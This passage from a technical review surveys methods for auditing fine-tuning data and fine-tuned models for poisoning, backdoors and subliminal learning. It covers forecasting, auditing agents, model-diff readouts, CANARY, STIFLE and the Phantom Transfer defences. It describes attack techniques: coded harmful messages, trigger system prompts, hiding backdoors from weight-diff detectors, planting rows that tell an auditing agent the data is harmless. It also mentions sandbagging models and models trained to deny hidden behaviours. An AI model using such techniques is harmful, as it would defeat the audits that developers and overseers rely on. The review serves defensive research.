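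The close match Bhalla and colleagues found (R² of 0.9) is between internal features. They also measured it on replies to prompts from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict answers to unfamiliar prompts. However, separate safety tests confirmed the predicted loss of safeguards in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Predicting that a model will learn an unwanted behaviour does not guarantee that it can be prevented. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning four narrower behaviours they had predicted, including flattery in physics and invented links in answers on sensitive topics. Their best interventions reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. One reason may be that the formula treats concepts as independent. The starting model already flattered users a good deal on other subjects,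 and it is hard to remove flattery about physics alone. Safeguards were easier to protect. Subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the reward during training made the models refuse more harmful requests without many extra refusals of harmless ones.

### Forecasting by reading

*Alignment Forecasting* treats predicting the effects of fine-tuning as a forecasting problem, like predicting an election or a war. Each question gives a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, and the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will meaningfully increase that failure. The benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

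Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one field. In the finance dataset, for example, the assistant makes confident predictions about prices and never mentions uncertainty. GPT-5 checked that every row contained the intended failure and that a safety reviewer would not flag it. Another six contain verified facts. The remaining 16 are samples of real fine-tuning collections, most with harmful rows mixed in at rates of 10%, 25% or 50%.

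To find out which failures emerged, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Each question has one misaligned option, and the model answers it 20 times. A failure counts as having emerged if the model chooses misaligned options more often than before training, and the increase is both statistically significant and larger than the drift the same model shows after training on the factual datasets. The second condition matters because some models change their answers after almost any fine-tuning.

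The forecaster is a logistic regression on four signals, all available before training:

- *f*, how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs with other models and datasets.
- *g*, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode. A second model gives this score after reading GPT-5's report on a sample of the rows.
- *G*, the highest such score for the dataset across all 16 failure modes.
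- *s*, how often the target model already chooses the misaligned options.

With each signal in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96*f* − 0.50*g* + 2.40*G* − 0.19*s*.

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. Raising both *g* and *G* by one standard deviation brings it to 48%, and raising *f* as well brings it to 71%. *G* is the largest of the *g* scores, and the two have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects. The negative weight on *g* therefore doesn't mean that a push towards deception makes deception less likely. Leaving *g* out doesn't make the forecasts worse.

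The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which were used in the fitting. Failures emerged in 95 of the 426 cases.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model asked about itself | 0.448 |
| Leading language models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Leading models shown results of weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
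| *f* and *s* only, without reading the dataset | 0.736 |
| All four signals | 0.801 |

The direct forecasts are surprisingly poor, given that the models could see 100 rows of the data. Forecasting only from how often each failure mode usually emerges gives an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the 17 language models achieved. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the four signals raised its AUROC to 0.785, but its probabilities were badly off, with an average squared error of 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Forecasting 22% every time would have given an error of about 0.173.

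Auditors usually have to compare datasets for a fixed failure mode, and reading the data helps them do this. The past frequency *f* of a failure mode is the same for every dataset, so it cannot rank them. Adding the starting rate *s* gives an average AUROC of 0.700 within a failure mode, and adding the two scores from reading the data raises it to 0.792.

On a balanced set of cases, half of which led to failures, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If its error rate is the same for failures and non-failures, then with failures in 22% of cases, as in the full test, about 60% of its alarms would be false, and 11% of the cases it cleared would still lead to failures. The forecasts are accurate enough to decide which datasets to test first, but an auditor shouldn't approve a dataset based on the forecast alone.

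### Using forecasts to filter rows

The researchers also used the forecasts to clean data. In each round, the forecaster predicts which failure modes the dataset is likely to cause, and a language model checks every row against this forecast and removes the rows that show the predicted behaviour. The rounds continue until no forecast exceeds the level for benign data.

On a test mixture that was half benign, the forecast helped the classifier detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing a task worse than one could. Without the forecast, the classifier found 2% of the sandbagging rows, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. With the forecast, it found 21%. It still missed most of them because a deliberately lazy answer to a coding question looks much like an ordinary mediocre one, even to a reader who knows what to look for.

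The more realistic test used 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. The forecast-based filter removed 244 rows. For comparison, the researchers removed 244 rows at random. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the rate of misaligned choices, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | All rows | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
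|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter lowered the rate on all three models, but random removal worked better on GPT-4.1. On Qwen3.5-4B, random removal doubled the rate. Removing random rows from a mostly harmless dataset shouldn't make it twice as harmful, so these small figures probably vary a lot between training runs. When the researchers replaced 100 of the rows with flattering business advice, giving the filter more to find, it reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

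Filtering had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. An automated auditor questioned versions of GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns, and a judge rated how concerning their behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the rows and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With a limit of 10 turns, the filtered version did slightly worse. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, so it may predict a model's answers to such questions better than the model's behaviour.

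### Borrowing results from other models

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compare reading the training data with a more direct source of evidence, the results of the same training on another model. They fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of each of 24 traits, one trait at a time, and measured how every other trait changed. They then checked how well various forecasts ranked these side effects.

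| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the traits and test questions | Up to 0.35 |
| Average side effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Same training on the other two models | 0.71 |

The average side effect competes surprisingly well as a forecast, given that it ignores which trait the data teaches. Much of fine-tuning's effect on these models was evidently a general drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was back towards the model's state before its developer trained it to be an assistant. An auditor who looks only for something wrong in the data will fail to predict this drift. The auditor can measure it by training the model once on harmless data of the same kind, then reuse the result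 for later datasets.

Instructing the model to show the trait takes almost no compute, but the auditor has to know what the data teaches. Auditors who don't know can instead put eight training examples in the prompt. This worked well for the untuned version of Qwen3.5-9B (a correlation of 0.67) but poorly for the assistant version (0.16), and most developers fine-tune assistants.

Some side effects would be hard for any reader to guess. Training on cooperative answers made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, although in people cooperativeness is associated with caring about others. Training a model to say that it is sentient strengthened its tendency to preserve itself. Each combination had only one training run, so individual effects are less certain than the overall comparison.

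### What each forecast needs, and where it fails

The choice between these methods depends largely on what the auditor already has.

| Method | What the auditor must name | Access to the model | Past training results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | A trait, with prompts that bring it out | Internal representations | None |
| MDF | Questions that would reveal the behaviour | Internal representations | Some, to choose α |
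| Features of preference data | Nothing | Internal representations | None |
| Four-signal forecaster | A list of failure modes | Answers only | About 1,000 outcomes |
| Results from other models | Traits to measure | None | Same data, other models |

A developer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service can't use the first three methods on that model. The four-signal forecaster works there, but only after someone has trained and tested many other models. Only the feature comparison can reveal a behaviour nobody thought of, if the autoencoder has a feature for it.

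Forecasts based on the data alone also don't account for how the developer will train. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases. For models they could train only through a provider's service, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. So the same rows can be dangerous under one set of training choices and nearly harmless under another. The four-signal forecaster has a related weakness. Three of its signals are the same for every model, so it mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general, even though models can respond very differently to the same rows.

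Backdoors are a harder problem for all of these methods. The multiple-choice questions measure how a model behaves without a trigger, so a perfect forecast of the answers could still miss a backdoor. Reading the data also works best when the rows contain recognisable failures. GPT-5 had confirmed one in every harmful row of the ten targeted datasets, but a list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls contains none. MDF can detect traces of such a preference in unmixed data, but a poisoner who diluted the rows with other data would remove most of that advantage.

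## Auditing the model after a trial fine-tune

Forecasts of what a fine-tune will do can miss a backdoor, or a trait that clean rows dilute, so an auditor may have to train a model on the dataset and examine the result. A trial fine-tune combines the effects of all the rows, including effects too weak to notice in any one of them, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which statistic of the data carries the harmful pattern. It also captures the influence of the starting model and the training settings.

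The auditor still has to find prompts that bring out the harmful behaviour. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 22.5 billion two-token triggers, far too many to try. Hughes, Xing and colleagues measured how hard the search is without the training data. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows what the attacker wanted, such as a model that stops refusing. Two methods that optimise a prompt to produce the harmful behaviour never recovered the planted trigger, because they found other strings that also made the model comply. A method that also estimates how sharply a token interferes with the weights behind refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Detecting that something was wrong with the models was easier than finding the trigger. For example, many unrelated strings produced harmful answers, and scores on a truthfulness test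 shifted by anything from −7.5 to +10 points.

The dataset makes this search much smaller, because a model can only learn a trigger that its training rows contain in some form. The auditor can collect the recurring phrases, system prompts and formats from those rows and add each one to the test questions. This is harder if the trigger is a topic or a combination of ordinary words, but the rows still provide a place to start.

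### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues automate this work with an AI agent, in their main tests Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent investigates one fine-tuning job and rates its risk from 0 to 10. It chooses its next step after seeing each result, and a typical audit takes about 20 steps. With the full set of tools, it can:

- read individual rows of the dataset;
- request a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model;
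- send the same prompt to the starting model and the fine-tuned model;
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests;
- run a version of that test adapted to the suspected attack, for instance with a system prompt copied from the dataset;
- write and run code.

The eight attacks fall into six kinds. Two train the model to answer harmful requests under a particular system prompt, and two teach it to exchange encoded harmful messages. One hides adversarial rows in ordinary data, where they make up 1% of the dataset. The other three use, respectively, insecure code, insecure code with a trigger, and number lists from a misaligned teacher model. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of these datasets. In the dataset with 1% adversarial rows, it flagged some ordinary rows and none of the adversarial ones.

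The five benign datasets were Alpaca, HelpSteer (a collection of helpful answers), questions about proteins and disease, instructions in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure code. The agent audited each of the 13 fine-tuned models 20 times with each set of tools.

| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
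| Reading rows | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Reading rows and questioning models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus summary of all rows | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| The same, plus adapted test instead of summary | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus both adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools, including code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

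An agent that could only question the models did little better than chance, because it needed the dataset rows to work out what to ask. In one audit of a coded attack, an agent with access to the rows learned the code from three of them, wrote a harmful question in it and sent the question to both models. The starting model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same code. Adapting the standard test to the attack helps for the same reason, and raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 20.3% to 47.7%.

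Summarising every row helps most when few rows are bad. An agent that reads 20 random rows from a dataset of 1,000 has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of ten adversarial rows. A smaller model writes the summary by reading the data 100 rows at a time and copying suspicious rows word for word for the agent to use in its own tests. With the summary, the agent detected the attack in which 1% of rows were adversarial, which it had mostly missed before. But the summariser looks for rows that seem adversarial, so it is unlikely to help when every row looks ordinary.

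The number lists had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks. When the agent did detect them, its reason was often partly mistaken. It suspected that the terse demands for numbers in the prompts were meant to unlock the model, tried the same wording on harmful questions, and got harmful answers. The guess was close, since the researchers who discovered subliminal learning had used a similar ending on their test questions to bring out misalignment. The tests included no data like that in *Phantom Transfer*, whose models other researchers have also audited after training.

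Auditors can also pool several of the agent's audits. Ten agents audit the same model independently, then an eleventh reads their conclusions, investigates further and gives the final score. With only the tools for reading rows and questioning models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single agent can fixate on the few rows it reads. Ten agents that each read 20 random rows would together have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the ten adversarial rows.

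Giving the agent a tool for running code seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at 5%. One or two benign audits with very high scores are enough to cause the jump at 1%, and the agent is very unlikely to have become thirteen times better at finding attacks.

The more serious problem is that there were only five benign datasets. Auditing Alpaca twenty times shows how consistently the agent judges Alpaca, but doesn't show how it would judge the next customer's data. A method that wrongly flags 45% of all benign datasets would still correctly pass all five in a random sample about 5% of the time. The absence of false alarms on five datasets therefore doesn't rule out a false positive rate too high for any provider to accept.

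It is also debatable whether all five were benign. The agent gave the protein dataset high scores because it mistook the rows for false medical information. But training on Alpaca does weaken refusals, and the model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor could get harmful answers out of any benign model. A provider therefore has to decide how much damage counts as harmful before it can measure the false positive rate.

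An audit with the two basic tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120. Detection also depended on the agent. With the same two tools, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at the same rate, while Qwen 2.5 72B mostly failed to bring out the harmful behaviour. An attacker could also include rows that target the agent, for instance by telling it the dataset is harmless. The researchers' attempts to distract the agent failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

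### Asking the model what it learned

Fine-tuned models are poor at describing what training has changed in them, but they can learn to do it better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known implanted behaviour. They then trained a single small set of added parameters, called an adapter, that makes each version describe its own behaviour when asked. Auditors can attach this adapter to any new fine-tune of the same starting model.

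The adapter was tested on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code. The training data for such models is either harmless or unreadable. The adapter's answers, condensed into five guesses per model, included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The answers described compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the code. An auditor would learn that refusals had weakened, but would have to return to the dataset to find out how to demonstrate it.

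On AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours and training to deny them, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent could make ten guesses for each model. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the result measures how well an auditor can name a behaviour that is present, but not how often the adapter would produce a false report for a clean model. One comparison suggests that false reports are common. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported something of the kind in 33.0% of answers, but similar models that didn't deliberately underperform also reported it in 15.8%.

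The adapter may also fail on behaviours that differ from those it was trained on. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested introspection adapters on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven of them with a hidden behaviour. The models reported the behaviour at rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

### Comparing the models on ordinary text

An auditor can also look for what changed in the model without knowing what to ask it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of web text through the starting model and the fine-tuned one. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' representations. When they converted these differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, even though the passages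 were unrelated to it. When they added an enlarged difference to the fine-tuned model as it wrote, the text resembled the fine-tuning data.

They gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. The agent identified the broad aim for 91% of the models when allowed to ask them five questions. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results got the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

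An auditor who has the dataset already knows its subject, so the readout is most useful when it contains something the rows do not. One of the 33 models developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, and its readout contained words such as "cat" and "kitty". Nobody could have predicted this preference from reading the lists. However, this is only one model, and the researchers chose it because it had acquired the preference reliably.

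The traces also weaken quickly when the fine-tuning data is mixed with unrelated text. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model permanently encodes what all the rows share. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data made them much weaker. With equal parts, the agent could no longer reliably name even the subject. Broad fine-tuning on conversations left little or no trace. Most developers train on mixtures, so an empty readout is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

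Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get more out of mixed data by comparing outputs instead of representations. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before it chooses the next one. For each position in a set of ordinary texts, they calculate

Δ(*v*) = logit of token *v* in the fine-tuned model − logit of *v* in the starting model,

and note the tokens with the largest increases. They then rank tokens by how often they appear among these. This can reveal a word that has become more likely but is still far too unlikely for the model to write. Diff Mining found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixing ratio the researchers tried, up to two parts of unrelated text to one of fine-tuning data. On models with dozens of implanted biases, it found words related to about a third of them. A variant that groups tokens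 whose scores rise in the same contexts separated two subjects, cake baking and comments in program code, that one model had learned together.

More elaborate methods don't necessarily find more. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains a relative of the sparse autoencoder on both models' representations at once, with extra weight on what changed. On ten models, including cases of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, it isolated the features responsible for the new behaviour. It outperformed methods based on ordinary sparse autoencoders but only matched those that use no autoencoder.

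*Localize-and-Detect* looks for a different kind of poisoning, in which biased content appears only when the model does a particular task, such as writing verse. It compares the next-token probabilities of the starting and fine-tuned models on 141 tasks and keeps the three tasks where they differ most. It then samples both models' answers on those tasks and looks for a string that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the starting model's. The tests covered 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean rows plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method detected stronger attacks better and raised few false alarms on clean models. Comparing internal representations located the poisoned task no better than comparing outputs.

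This method assumes that the list of tasks includes the poisoned one. An auditor who has the dataset can build the list from its prompts, which makes that assumption much safer. A bias that the model phrases differently each time would be harder to find, because the method searches for repeated strings.

### Which comparison is hardest to fool

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested methods that compare outputs, representations or weights on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method ranks words, and its score is the rank of the highest-placed word that names the hidden behaviour. When an ordinary backdoor made the model mention whales, Diff Mining ranked a whale word first. The researchers then trained another version with a penalty for favouring such words when the trigger was absent. The backdoor still worked, but the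 highest-placed whale word fell to 8,582nd.

Comparing the weights ranked a whale-related word first in both versions. This method finds the main directions that fine-tuning added to each layer's output, then estimates how each direction would affect the model's final output. It ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, someone can hide the backdoor from this method by rearranging the weights without changing what the model computes. This rearrangement doesn't affect the other two comparisons.

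A poisoner who supplies only data cannot use either trick. One requires control over the training objective and the other requires access to the finished weights, and in a trial fine-tune the auditor controls both. These results are therefore more encouraging for someone auditing a dataset than for someone who has downloaded a finished model. Adding clean rows might partly imitate the penalty, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

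They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Most controls raised no false alarm, but the one for the backdoor that switches off refusals did. With LoRA training, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high for this control, which always refused, as for the backdoored model. An auditor could tell from the readout that training had affected refusals, but not whether it had weakened them. A method that searches the weights for the trigger ranked it first or second in several cases, but ranked it just as high in the controls, so an auditor has to try each candidate trigger on the model before drawing a conclusion.

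### CANARY

Word lists need interpretation. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, instead calculates a single score for contamination. The auditor runs 10 to 30 prompts through the starting model and the fine-tuned one and takes the difference *h*₁ − *h*₀ between their representations of the last token. A sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model converts this difference into features. The method sets features that reflect style and formatting to zero, converts the rest back and measures the length of the result:

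score = ‖*D*(*m*(*E*(*h*₁ − *h*₀)))‖².

*E* converts its input to features, *m* removes the stylistic ones, and *D* converts the rest back. The auditor compares the scores with those of a model fine-tuned on clean data, so the method needs a clean reference dataset and a second training run.

In the main test, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical answers, 1% to 20% of which were harmful. The AUROC was 1.000 at every rate. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score does not respond to just any change in the data.

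The AUROC compares the scores of prompts under a contaminated model and a clean one, so it shows only that these particular models are easy to tell apart. It doesn't show that the method would rarely flag the many different clean models a provider sees. The separation also hardly depends on the amount of poison. It was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful rows, 2.99 with 10% and 3.67 with 20%, although Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share of harmful rows assumes that the shift is proportional to that share. The score may partly reflect some other difference between the training runs.

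Parekh also reports that a test of outputs found no harm below 7.5% contamination. Yet in a later experiment, a model with 5% contamination gave harmful answers 70% of the time, and removing 16 features reduced that rate to 10%. The prompts may have differed, but an auditor who had used the later experiment's prompts would not have needed CANARY.

The harmful rows contained medical advice that a knowledgeable reader could have recognised as harmful by reading each row on its own. In a harder version, Parekh rewrote the advice in benign-sounding clinical language, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000 from 2% contamination upwards. The rewritten rows are harder to spot, but their content is still harmful. Parekh did not test the case that matters most here, rows with harmless content such as number lists or selected preference data.

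Detection was weaker in two other cases. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the AUROC fell to about 0.82 at 5% contamination because scores under the clean model varied much more. With a small LoRA adapter on the main model, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method, so weaker detection with it would affect many real audits.

### Finding a trait that several datasets share

Egan and colleagues designed a method, STIFLE, for subliminal learning, where the auditor may not know what trait to look for. It uses several datasets that the same teacher generated for different tasks. The auditor fine-tunes the starting model on each dataset separately and records the update, which is the change in all the parameters. If the teacher has a hidden trait, every update should contain about the same amount of it, while the skills the datasets teach should vary.

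Let Δ₁, …, Δ*ₘ* be the updates and Δ̄ their average. The scatter matrix

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ (Δ*ⱼ* − Δ̄)(Δ*ⱼ* − Δ̄)ᵀ

records how much the updates disagree in each direction. The estimated direction of the trait is *S*⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the directions in which the updates disagree most.

Suppose there are five datasets and only two directions, at right angles, one for the trait and one for a skill. The numbers below are invented.

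| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.008 | 125 |
| Skill | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |

The average update points mainly towards the skill, whose coefficient is five times the trait's. The trait and the skill are uncorrelated in this example, so multiplying by *S*⁻¹ divides each mean by its variance. The trait's coefficient is then 200 times the skill's, so the estimate points almost exactly along the trait.

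Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate will be close to the trait under three assumptions. The trait must push every update the same way, and more consistently than any skill does. The trait's strength must not rise or fall with the strength of any skill, which should hold if the tasks don't require the trait. Effects specific to single datasets must roughly cancel out in the average.

A harmless habit that all the datasets share can violate the consistency assumption. If every dataset also teaches the model to give short answers, with a mean coefficient of 4 and a variance of 0.032, that habit also gets a weight of 125. The estimate would then mix the trait and the habit equally, so the datasets should differ in format as well as subject.

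The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine favourite animals. For each animal, a teacher model generated data for ten tasks, including number lists, program code, news summaries and lists of minerals. The researchers estimated the trait's direction from nine updates and removed it from the tenth. The real updates had about 20 million parameters, and nine updates can differ from one another in at most eight independent directions, so the full matrix *S* has no inverse. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible.

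Subtracting the update's component along the estimated direction once suppressed the preference for the animal without harming performance on any of the tasks measured. They also found a way to identify the trait without already suspecting it. When they subtracted the component five to eight times over, the model started to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Larger multiples produced gibberish. An auditor could try a range of multiples and look for a subject that keeps coming up.

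Egan and colleagues describe STIFLE as a screening procedure. It always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find, and they did not measure how often people who inspect the amplified model would find a real trait or imagine one in a clean model. Its detection and false positive rates are therefore unknown. The teachers received the same instruction for every task, which probably made the trait unusually consistent. A trait that appears only with a trigger might be less consistent, and Egan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

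Few auditors will have ten datasets from one teacher. An auditor with a large mixture could group the rows by the model that wrote them and then by task, if the records include that information, and train on each group. Nobody has tested STIFLE this way. The student and teacher would also usually need to share a starting model, as in most subliminal learning.

### Cost, access and typical failures

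The trial fine-tune costs a provider nothing extra if the audit finds no problem, because the provider can release the same model to the customer. A developer deciding whether to use somebody else's data may have to pay for a model they then discard. The table lists what each method needs besides that training run.

| Method | Access | Additional work | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | Dataset and answers from both models | About $1 per basic audit | Patterns it cannot infer from the rows |
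| Introspection adapter | Weights | Hundreds of models with known behaviours, once per starting model | Behaviours unlike those in its training |
| Diff Mining | Scores for all tokens from both models | Running ordinary text through both | Backdoors with no trace on ordinary text |
| Activation differences | Internal representations | Running ordinary text through both | Mixed or broad training data |
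| Weight differences | Weights | Estimating each layer's effect on the output, once per starting model | Clean training that affects the same behaviour |
| CANARY | Internal representations | A sparse autoencoder and a clean fine-tune | LoRA training, or a noisy clean baseline |
| STIFLE | Weights | One fine-tune per dataset | Harmless habits that all datasets share |

At the average price Egler and colleagues paid, ten fine-tunes for STIFLE would cost $1,200, far more than even a pooled audit by eleven agents. A provider can use every method on the list, but a developer who uses its fine-tuning service can usually run only the auditing agent.

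The methods also complement each other. An agent that reads the rows can work out how to trigger a coded attack but can learn little from lists of numbers. Activation differences exposed a preference learned from such lists, but they can't show whether a change in the model is harmful. Egler and colleagues suggest giving their agent access to such comparisons. The agent could then look for results that the rows don't explain and question the model about them.

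## How the audits fare against data built to look clean

The October 2026 version of *Phantom Transfer* contains the hardest published test of defences applied to the data. Its datasets look like ordinary short answers to everyday instructions, but each carries a hidden preference, taken from the model that wrote it, for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on each dataset. They then asked about 50 questions, such as which country the model liked best, and counted the answers that named the target. After training on data written by Gemma-3, the models named the target in 51% of answers, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and target, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data from the same source. The preference also spread to models unrelated to Gemma-3, which rarely happens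 with the owl numbers, so a developer can't rely on a different starting model to avoid it.

### The defences

Some of the defences come in two versions. The ordinary version is for an auditor who suspects poisoning but doesn't know how it works or what it targets. The oracle version uses information that no real auditor would have.

| Defence | Ordinary version | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Deletes 10% of rows | None |
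| Word frequency | Compares word counts with Alpaca | Compares them with a clean copy of the dataset |
| Language-model judge | Reads up to 1,000 rows, lists suspicious themes, then checks every row for them | Checks every row with a full description of the attack and its target |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewrites every answer | None |
| Four representation methods | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE, isolation forest | None |
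| Trained classifier | None | Learns from labelled rows with the same four preferences |

Random removal is a control, since any filter that deletes rows might weaken an attack just by shrinking the dataset. The judge and the paraphraser are both GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

### Poison the judge could find

The researchers first checked that their defences worked on known attacks. Like the word filter, the ordinary judge found every poisoned row in the backdoor dataset with an odd inserted word. It also flagged 6.0% of the clean rows, which the researchers attributed to rows misaligned for other reasons. The oracle judge found all the rows with Hitler's biography, at a false positive rate of 0.07%. It also found all the poisoned rows in the dataset about Israeli dishes, where the oracle word filter had found none.

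They also rebuilt two covert attacks that Davies and colleagues had used to show the limits of pointwise checks. In these attacks, innocuous replies encode the answers to questions, which in the rebuilt versions were harmless quiz questions. GPT-5, which received the complete code, flagged all 1,035 encoded rows and none of 1,035 clean ones.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the clean rows were plain multiple-choice questions and the judge could have told the two kinds apart by format alone. The researchers did not test a judge without the code. They also didn't train any models on these datasets, so the test doesn't show how a model trained on the filtered data would behave.

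### Poison the filters missed

No word filter or judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned rows in the data with hidden preferences. The last column below shows how often the trained models named the target, averaged over the same 16 combinations.

| Defence | Poisoned rows flagged | Target named after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random removal | – | 56% |
| Word frequency, ordinary | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
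| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, ordinary | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | – | 36% |

The ordinary judge flagged 7.8% of the rows in a clean dataset of the same kind, a larger share than in any of the poisoned ones. An auditor who ranked the datasets by this share would have put the clean one at the top.

The rows that the oracle judge did flag show how hard it is to tell the poisoned data from harmless data. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, one prompt asks for two examples of a liquid, and the answer is tea and rain. The judge correctly flagged this row as poisoned, but many harmless datasets must contain similar answers.

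Small differences in the last column mean little. Each combination had only one training run, and with 50 questions a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Deleting rows at random presumably doesn't strengthen a preference, so the rise from 51% to 56% shows roughly how large the noise is. Paraphrasing had more effect than the filters, but the effect was uneven. In GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the preference for Reagan from 76% to 24%, while the preference for the United Kingdom rose from 46% to 52%.

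The researchers tested the remaining defences only with GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Preference | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

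The classifier labels each row as clean or as one of the four preferences, and discards any row it doesn't label clean. It stopped only the preference for Stalin, which was also the one it recognised best. The number of deleted rows doesn't explain this, because 9,346 rows of the Stalin data remained after filtering, compared with 4,266 rows of the data favouring the United Kingdom.

The researchers report the classifier's accuracy as about 30% in one place and 40% in another, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier this weak is nearly useless for cleaning a dataset, but it might still recognise a poisoned one. Suppose, hypothetically, that it labels 40% of clean rows and 35% of poisoned rows as clean. Over 10,000 rows, each share has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the 5-point gap would be easy to detect if the auditor had a clean dataset of the same kind for comparison. The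 researchers did not try this comparison.

### Questioning the finished models

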